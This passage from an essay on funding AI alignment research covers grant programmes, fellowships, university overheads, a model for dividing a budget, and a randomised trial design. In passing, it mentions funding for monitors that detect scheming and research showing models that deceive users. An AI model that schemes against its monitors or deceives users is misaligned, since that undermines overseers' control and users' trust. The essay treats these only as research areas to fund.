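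Those interests also affect what a company publishes. It gains from research that makes its model follow instructions better, and may lose from research showing that its model deceives users. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written by a grantmaker with an interest in the conclusion, argues that labs may play down serious risks and that outsiders are freer to criticise them. Its claim that labs don't focus on training newcomers is out of date, since several now run fellowships, but its argument about incentives still holds. Secrecy also does more harm in alignment than in most commercial research, because a safety method protects people only from systems whose developers know about it.

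The model also assumes that scientists cannot be self-employed, so it does not directly cover independent researchers. They can choose their topics as academics do, but the model relies on a lasting commitment to that freedom, which a short stipend does not provide.

### Companies that pay outsiders

Companies also fund outside researchers. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, a fund that opened in July 2025 with £15 million and is led by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. That estimate covers a narrower category of work than the $40 million that Open Philanthropy's technical safety team granted.

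The fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) by the time it made its first awards in February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed the fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage of the first round | Number |
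|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted for a full application | 101 |
| Funded | 60 |

About 7 per cent of applicants won a grant. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects). The institute gives no overall split between universities and other recipients. Of the three projects it describes in detail, two come from universities (economists at Yale and MIT, and a team at Stanford) and one from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

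OpenAI's gift has unusually clear additionality. The gift came after reviewers had assessed the proposals, and OpenAI said it would increase the number funded. At the average grant size, it paid for about 12 projects, while the same sum spent inside OpenAI would have been hard to notice.

The project is less dependable as a source of continuing support. The announcement of the first awards promised another round in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants.

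The AI Safety Fund is smaller and less focused on alignment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, and it had just over $10 million. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. Four were universities and none was an individual. Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming, but many of the other projects concerned biological or cyber attacks. A separate body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute began to close in 2025, and the Forum then took over.

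Company fellowships do reach individuals. OpenAI's first fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing credits. Together, the stipend and credits come to roughly $150,000 over the whole period, six times the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant. Each fellow gets a mentor from OpenAI and has to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset.

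Fellows get no access to OpenAI's internal systems, however, so they miss the main advantage of working at a lab. The five-month term also favours questions that can be answered quickly. Anthropic runs a similar programme, whose participants usually publish their work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Both companies can use these programmes to assess potential hires over an extended period. That may be good for the fellows, but a programme that recruits for a company's own teams does not necessarily increase the number of researchers outside the company.

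### Universities

A grant to a university can pay for assistants and equipment, but its most valuable effect could be persuading a professor to change topic. The Yale and MIT economists in the Alignment Project study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and would certainly have done some kind of research without the grant. If it moves them to alignment for two years, the field gains experienced people it could not have hired. But a professor can also describe existing work as alignment research without changing it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which asks for research that would not happen without its money. Applicants will naturally say this is true of their own proposals, so a funder should compare each proposal with the applicant's recent publications.

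Universities also charge overhead to help pay for buildings and administration. Many American universities have negotiated rates above 50 per cent with the federal government, while many private foundations pay no more than 10 or 15 per cent. A $1 million grant leaves $625,000 for the research at a 60 per cent rate and about $870,000 at 15 per cent. Even at the higher rate, a university can be good value compared with a small nonprofit, because the donor does not pay for most of the professor's time. At a small nonprofit, total costs are often twice the salaries.

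Equipment is another possible gap. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $2.6 million over three years so that Professor Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory could buy computing power.

#### Slow hiring and short grants

The Alignment Project wanted work to start about two weeks after an agreement was signed, and its default grant lasted a year. Applicants objected that they could not recruit anyone so quickly. If hiring a postdoctoral researcher takes six months and the end date stays fixed, only half of a one-year grant period remains. The UK AI Security Institute allowed applicants to build recruitment into their timetable, and preferred but did not require an early start (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

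Short grants suit doctoral students even less well. The project would pay for a student's work during the grant but not for a full four-year doctorate, so the professor had to find the remaining money. The grant also ended if the researcher moved to another university. Junior academics move often, so a funder who wants to support a particular person should let that person take the money to a new university.

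To get tenure, a professor needs publications that colleagues in the department will respect, and a web post that changes how a lab trains its models may count for little. This pressure lowers α in the model, the chance that a free scientist will choose the most useful work. A donor can look for academics whose careers already benefit from alignment research, or for tenured ones who no longer need the department's approval.

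#### Rules that exclude individuals

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* invited "independent team[s]" as well as universities, start-ups and nonprofits, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with a host organisation for the length of the grant, so most doctoral students could not lead a project. The institute said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the money, and that people without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win funding.

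The Alignment Project also paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had reported on their progress. A university can easily wait for its money, but a person living on a grant needs a host that will advance their wages. These rules protect public money from fraud and from projects that never start, but they also mean the project cannot replace a fund that pays individuals directly.

An intermediary can make university grants easier to arrange, but it may add its own restrictions. FAR.AI has used $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support researchers at universities including Berkeley, Maryland and ETH Zurich. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it has too few staff to evaluate open applications.

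### What independence from companies requires

Outside researchers who use a company's money, models or credits can still be independent under the right terms. Someone other than the company should choose the projects. OpenAI says its gift to the Alignment Project does not influence selection, but the project's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so this assurance depends on OpenAI's restraint. Frontier companies have more control over the AI Safety Fund now that their own association runs it.

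Researchers also need the right to publish results that the company dislikes. The Alignment Project decided publication restrictions case by case and warned that investors in for-profit recipients might have commercial concerns. A delay of a few weeks to fix a security flaw is reasonable, but an open-ended right to object would let a company suppress a finding. Donors should read these terms before they pay for the work, since researchers who have spent a year on it are in a poor position to negotiate.

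Even if a company cannot block a researcher's paper, it can decline to renew the researcher's access to its models. Patents similarly limited academics' access to certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by a team that included Aghion and Stern, found that when the US National Institutes of Health negotiated easier terms in the late 1990s, new researchers entered the field and explored a wider range of questions. AI researchers can avoid the problem of losing access by using models that anyone can download, because no company can revoke access to the downloaded copies. The grants from Thinking Machines Lab support such work, though experiments that use its credits must run on its platform.

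When research does need a company's private models, a donor can at least pay for the work, so that the company controls only the access. Suppose an outside group of five people costs $1.5 million a year. If the company pays and then withdraws its funding after an unwelcome report, the group closes. If a donor pays, the company can still withdraw its models, but the group can publish what it found, say publicly that it has lost access, and move on to another company's systems.

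## How to divide a budget, and how far the evidence carries over

A donor who pays an outside group to study a company's models has less left for stipends, seed grants and university posts. A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent on each use does the same amount of good. If another dollar for small organisations would do more good than the last dollar given to individuals, the donor should move money from individuals to small organisations until the difference disappears.

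### From the rule to a split

Suppose each type of recipient produces a·x^b when it receives x dollars in total. Here a measures how much good that type does with a given sum, and b is the elasticity of output. One more dollar adds

a·b·x^(b−1).

At the best split this has the same value for every type. Call that value λ and solve for x:

x = (a·b/λ)^(1/(1−b)).

Since b and λ are the same for all types, each type's share is proportional to a^(1/(1−b)). This is the same formula used earlier to divide money among researchers of unequal ability.

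For illustration, let a be 1 for independent researchers, 2 for small organisations and 1 for universities. Nobody has measured the real values. The table also includes logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a group's funding adds the same amount of good and each group's share of the budget is proportional to its a.

| Returns | Independent researchers | Small organisations | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
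| Logarithmic | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| b = 0.5 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| b = 0.625 | 12% | 76% | 12% |
| b = 0.8 | 3% | 94% | 3% |

The right b depends on how quickly a funder runs out of good opportunities. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the formula a·x^b by assuming that good opportunities become rarer as a power of their quality and that the funder takes the best first. For every $4 million of opportunities above a given quality, $1 million are above twice that quality if b is 0.5, but only $125,000 are if b is 0.8.

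According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used the equivalent of 0.625 for GiveWell, which recommends charities, and treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Owen Cotton-Barratt had argued that returns to work on a problem of unknown difficulty are roughly logarithmic, but in a reply to the post he thought the power form might suit research funding better, because a funder can always find more mediocre research to pay for.

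Getting the split somewhat wrong reduces the total less than the table might suggest. When b is 0.5, giving each type a third of the budget produces 94 per cent of the best possible total, and when b is 0.8 it produces 82 per cent. Giving everything to small organisations produces 82 and 99 per cent respectively. But if the donor misjudges which type is best and gives everything to universities, the figures fall to 41 and 49 per cent.

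Few grantmakers calculate anything like this. A manager discussing the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023 grant recommendations* described a rougher method, which was to compare each proposal with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. For a proposal that cost five times as much as a breakeven grant, the manager asked whether five breakeven grants would do more good. Applied to every type of recipient, this comparison gives the same result as the formula.

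The formula doesn't account for the minimum an organisation needs to open, so it can allocate only a third of that sum. It also leaves out how recipients respond. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) warns donors not to think only on the margin. One reason to agree is that a donor who funds only budget gaps gives organisations an incentive to leave gaps in their budgets.

### Additionality, evaluators' time and uncertainty

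If half of the small organisations' results would have happened without the donor, their a falls from 2 to 1, and each type should receive a third of the budget, whatever the value of b. If a frontier company also started with an a of 2, but only a fifth of a gift added to its alignment work, as in the earlier example, its a would fall to 0.4. With b at 0.5, it would then receive less than 3 per cent of the budget.

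The money spent on evaluation matters much less. A cost of 9 per cent, typical of the earlier $50,000 grant, lowers a by about 4 per cent when b is 0.5. But evaluators' time can matter a great deal. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, where he works, would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. At 1,330 hours of grant work a year, each hour moves about $22,500.

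A ten-hour evaluation of a $50,000 stipend therefore delays $225,000 of other grants. If a year's delay reduces their value by a fifth, the loss is $45,000, almost as much as the stipend. 80,000 Hours may have an interest in a high estimate, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient and wants readers to become grantmakers, but even half of Muehlhauser's figure would make small grants expensive for a large foundation.

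The best split is more even when the donor is uncertain about a. Suppose a donor knows that one type is twice as productive as each of the other two, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is small organisations and a 25 per cent chance for each of the others. The expected value of a is then 1.5 for small organisations and 1.25 for each of the others. Compared with a donor who is certain that small organisations are the more productive type, the best share for them falls from 94 to 55 per cent when b is 0.8, and from 67 to 42 per cent when b is 0.5.

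A donor who spreads money in the first year may also learn which type is best. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists the information a grant will produce among the reasons for making it. If the donor began with equal thirds and learned the true values after a year, the second year's total would rise by 22 per cent with b at 0.8, but by only 6 per cent with b at 0.5.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) models someone who cannot tell whether an approach failed because it was bad or because the problem is hard. In the model, the best plan is to alternate between new approaches and ones abandoned earlier, whereas returning to an abandoned approach would never make sense if the difficulty were known. A funder whose first ten stipends to individuals achieve little is in a similar position, because individuals may be poor recipients or the research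 may be slow for everyone. If organisations also produced disappointing results, the funder would have a reason to try individuals again.

### From biomedical laboratories to alignment

Almost all the evidence a donor could use to estimate a and b comes from other fields, mostly university biomedicine. The table gives a judgement of how each difference between those fields and alignment research changes four pieces of advice that donors might take from the evidence.

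| Difference in alignment | Fund people, not projects | Make smaller grants to more people | Back riskier work | Prefer teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, not established professors | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Stronger |
| Success means reduced risk, not citations | Weaker | Weaker | Unclear | Slightly weaker |
| A few years to have an effect, not decades | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger for existing teams |
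| AI agents are changing the methods | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker |
| Dozens of grants, not thousands | Unclear | Stronger | Weaker | Little change |

Newcomers have short records, so a funder is more likely to give freedom to the wrong person or back an idea that has already failed. Small grants achieve less for people without a salary, and newcomers have the most to gain from having good researchers nearby.

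Alignment funding aims to reduce risk, which citations may measure poorly. The HHMI study found that HHMI investigators wrote more highly cited papers, but researchers who are free to choose their questions may prefer ones that interest their peers to ones that make AI systems safer. Counting papers also undervalues shared tools and large experiments, which small grants rarely buy. Citations could understate or overstate the value of risky work. A method that every developer adopts might be worth thousands of ordinary papers, a wider gap than citations record, but an alignment project can also do harm, which citation counts can't show because they never fall below zero. Teams have more authors to publicise a paper, so their lead in citations may exaggerate their lead in usefulness.

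If research has to influence systems that companies build before 2030, long appointments and slow, risky projects lose much of their value. Highly novel articles took about four years to overtake others among the most cited, and HHMI gave researchers freedom for terms of at least five years. Existing teams can start at once, but recipients need time to hire, so doubling a grant will not double the work done in six months. That makes b lower over short periods, which favours spreading the money.

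**AI agents** can make a detailed plan out of date in months if they learn to do half of it, which is a reason to pay capable people and let them change course. Agents also make it easier to try an unlikely idea and drop it, and they do some of the work of junior colleagues. Their cost is the main reason to make grants larger. Most of the studies cover researchers who didn't have agents, so the older findings are least reliable where agents change how research is done.

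The NIH makes enough grants to expect roughly average results, but a funder making 30 grants may find that one recipient accounts for most of the value. Splitting the budget into smaller grants makes the outcome depend less on any one choice. A funder this small also learns less from long shots, because 20 of them may well produce no successes. Funders in a small field often know the applicants, which gives them better information about people but also more opportunity for favouritism.

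Adding up the columns would be a mistake because some differences matter much more than others. For grant size, the lack of a salary probably outweighs all the other differences.

The theory of how to reward researchers may also carry over imperfectly. Manso's contract delays rewards partly because the researcher might shirk. Wu considers an entrepreneur who wants to succeed but spends too long on each approach. If failures reveal nothing about how hard the project is, the investor should offer the largest share for early success, because trying a new approach early also raises the chance of success later. Learning about difficulty favors larger shares for later success, because both sides grow pessimistic as failures accumulate and the investor has to offer more to keep the search broad. Many independent alignment researchers could earn far more elsewhere, so persisting with a poor approach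 may be a bigger danger than shirking. Regular conversations about what else they have tried might help more than a delayed bonus.

### What short timelines favour

People who expect transformative AI within a few years disagree about whether short timelines favour existing organisations or fast, small grants. The argument for existing organisations is that new ones take time to build. Suppose a new group needs 18 months to hire people and become productive, while an established one can add a team in six. With three years left, the established group gets 30 productive months and the new one gets 18, so the established group gets 67 per cent more. With ten years left, it gets only 12 per cent more. Even Hobbhahn, who argued for more organisations, accepted that joining an existing one and helping it grow is normally wiser.

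*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues that donors should act quickly. Good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. New large donors will at first choose among existing organisations, so small donors who seed projects now influence what those larger donors can expand later. Many of the post's examples are political campaigns with fixed election dates, and research has fewer such deadlines.

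The speed of funding decisions does matter for some researchers. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two people leaving a major lab who founded an organisation with seed funding from Coefficient. Both had other offers, and she thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

The two views conflict less if the donor distinguishes quick decisions from quick results. Those two researchers could begin useful work immediately. A novice with a fast grant may still need a year to learn the field, and a seed grant produces results only if the new group has time to grow and a larger funder to support it. Very short timelines therefore favour existing teams and experienced individuals. Timelines of five to ten years give seed grants and training much more time to produce results.

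Donors must also decide how much weight to give short timelines. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note from Forethought, questions the common assumption that money does the most good in scenarios where AI arrives soonest. In a toy model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors spend 5 per cent of their money a year if they expect AGI within a decade, and nothing for the first 50 years if their median forecast is a century away. The model's author has limited confidence in it, partly because it assumes that extra money produces research immediately.

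### Three budgets

Alignment funders have published little about how to divide money by type of recipient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its 2026 budget of $20 million to $40 million by subject. Half goes to a main track. The freedom and fairness tracks get a tenth each, as do the rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. An independent researcher can apply only through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages the money. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research offered about $40 million and left grant size and purpose open. In both cases, the amount each type of recipient gets depends mainly on who applies and wins.

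#### A donor with $100,000

The shares in the formula describe the best division of everyone's money, so this donor can ignore them. A gift of $100,000 is too small to change the marginal return much for any type of recipient, so all of it should go where other donors give too little. If the best split would give individuals $50 million from all donors together, but they receive only $5 million, then with b at 0.5 the next dollar to an individual does 3.2 times as much good as it would at the best split.

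The right individual is hard to find. EA Funds, which is raising money for its own fund, argues that people giving alone bear nearly the full overhead on each grant and mostly hear about visible projects, which need their money least. It accepts that some well-connected donors can do better than a fund. A donor who knows a capable researcher's work could decide within a week to fund a year of it. Anyone else would probably do better to choose a fund or a regrantor, since fifty hours of searching, at $150 an hour, would cost 7.5 per cent of a $100,000 budget.

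#### A fund with $5 million

With the illustrative values and b at 0.5, the fund would spend about $830,000 on individuals, $3.3 million on small organisations and $830,000 on universities. That pays for eight stipends of $100,000, 13 seed grants of $250,000 and four university grants of about $200,000. If the fund accepts one application in three and spends ten hours on each of the 75 applications, it needs 750 hours, a little over half of one grantmaker's year.

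The fund can therefore look carefully at people a large foundation has no time to consider. It should give individuals and new groups a larger share than the formula gives them, because larger funders already support the established organisations. Coefficient Giving has invited other donors to correct its blind spots. It admits it was slow to respond to the rising value of technical safety work, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to its grantees. The fund also needs to keep some money for renewals, or its best first grants may run out before anyone else notices the results.

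#### A foundation with $500 million

The same shares would give individuals $83 million, or 830 stipends of $100,000. Choosing the recipients would occupy about 17 full-time grantmakers, assuming the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate and ten hours per application. Hazell estimated that the whole field had 30 to 60 grantmakers. There may also be fewer than 830 suitable people. The foundation could start with less than $83 million and give part of it to several smaller funds and regrantors with different views. Its own staff could concentrate on what only a large funder can provide, such as shared computing, long commitments to organisations and experiments on large models.

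The foundation also has to decide when to spend. In a draft, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5 per cent of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, in its response *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, prefers 30 to 50 per cent. For this foundation, that means $150 million to $250 million instead of $25 million.

MacAskill expects AI investments to earn high returns, and expects donors to be able to buy research later from AI systems that fully replace human labour. Manifund replies that other future donors already hold AI shares. If the foundation's money grows tenfold, theirs will too, and once they start giving, the foundation's gifts will be a smaller share of the total. This argument works if a gift's value depends on its share of all giving, which is roughly true when returns are logarithmic. It would fail if a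 dollar bought enough more research later than it does now. Manifund runs a grant platform and so benefits from early giving, but its point that new organisations need years to grow is a good reason to spend well above 5 per cent.

Waiting also exposes the foundation to a crash. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely frontier companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. If the foundation kept $350 million in AI shares, an 80 per cent fall in their value would leave $70 million. The foundation should keep money it has promised to grantees in safer assets.

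### Finding out which recipients do best

Sempere's small review seems to be the only published comparison of what alignment grants achieved by type of recipient, and no alignment funder appears to have published a randomised or cutoff study of its grants. The nearest substitute is a set of forecasts in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026), in which an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch describes running its AI system on 18 open proposals. For each project, the system estimated the chance that outsiders would make serious use of the work by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The table converts five of the results into percentage points gained per $100,000.

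| Applicant | First part of the request | Gain per $100,000 | Remainder | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thane Ruthenis (individual) | $50,000 | 16 | $150,000 | 3.3 |
| Abram Demski (individual) | $50,000 | 12 | $94,000 | 5.3 |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | 5 | $620,000 | 1.9 |
| Timaeus | $150,000 | 0.7 | $439,000 | 0.5 |
| Transluce | $500,000 | 0.8 | $1.46 million | 0.4 |

The individuals look much better per dollar, and the first part of each request adds more per dollar than the rest. Timaeus had a 46 per cent chance of success without the donation, so a donor who chose likely successes would have ranked it far too high. But the outcomes differ in value. Transluce needed two frontier labs or government institutes to document its tools in official evaluations, which is harder than having two safety groups adopt an idea. The comparison includes only two individuals, and FutureSearch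 sells the forecasting tool. Even in 2029, nobody will be able to check the gains directly, because each project will have received only one level of funding.

Comparing past grants could be a cheap first step. Manifund's *Trace* lists AI safety grants from public sources by funder and recipient. An evaluator could sample a hundred grants to individuals and a hundred to organisations, then ask experts to rate the results without knowing who funded them. The comparison would still be subject to selection effects, since funders choose individuals and organisations for different reasons.

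An experiment could avoid this by randomising the kind of support people receive instead of whether they receive any. A funder would find applicants willing to accept either arrangement, then draw lots to give half of them stipends to work alone and pay existing small organisations to employ the others. After two years, experts would judge the work without knowing who had done it or where. The experiment would need about 175 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations four times out of five. At $100,000 a year for a stipend and $200,000 for a post, that comes to $52.5 million a year. The foundation could afford this, and most of the money would pay for research it might have funded anyway. A $5 million fund could pay for one year with 16 people in each group, but an experiment that small would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

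The organisations would have to approve every applicant before the draw, since few would employ someone they had not chosen. The result would therefore apply to people an organisation was willing to hire, and would not settle whether to fund people every employer had turned down.
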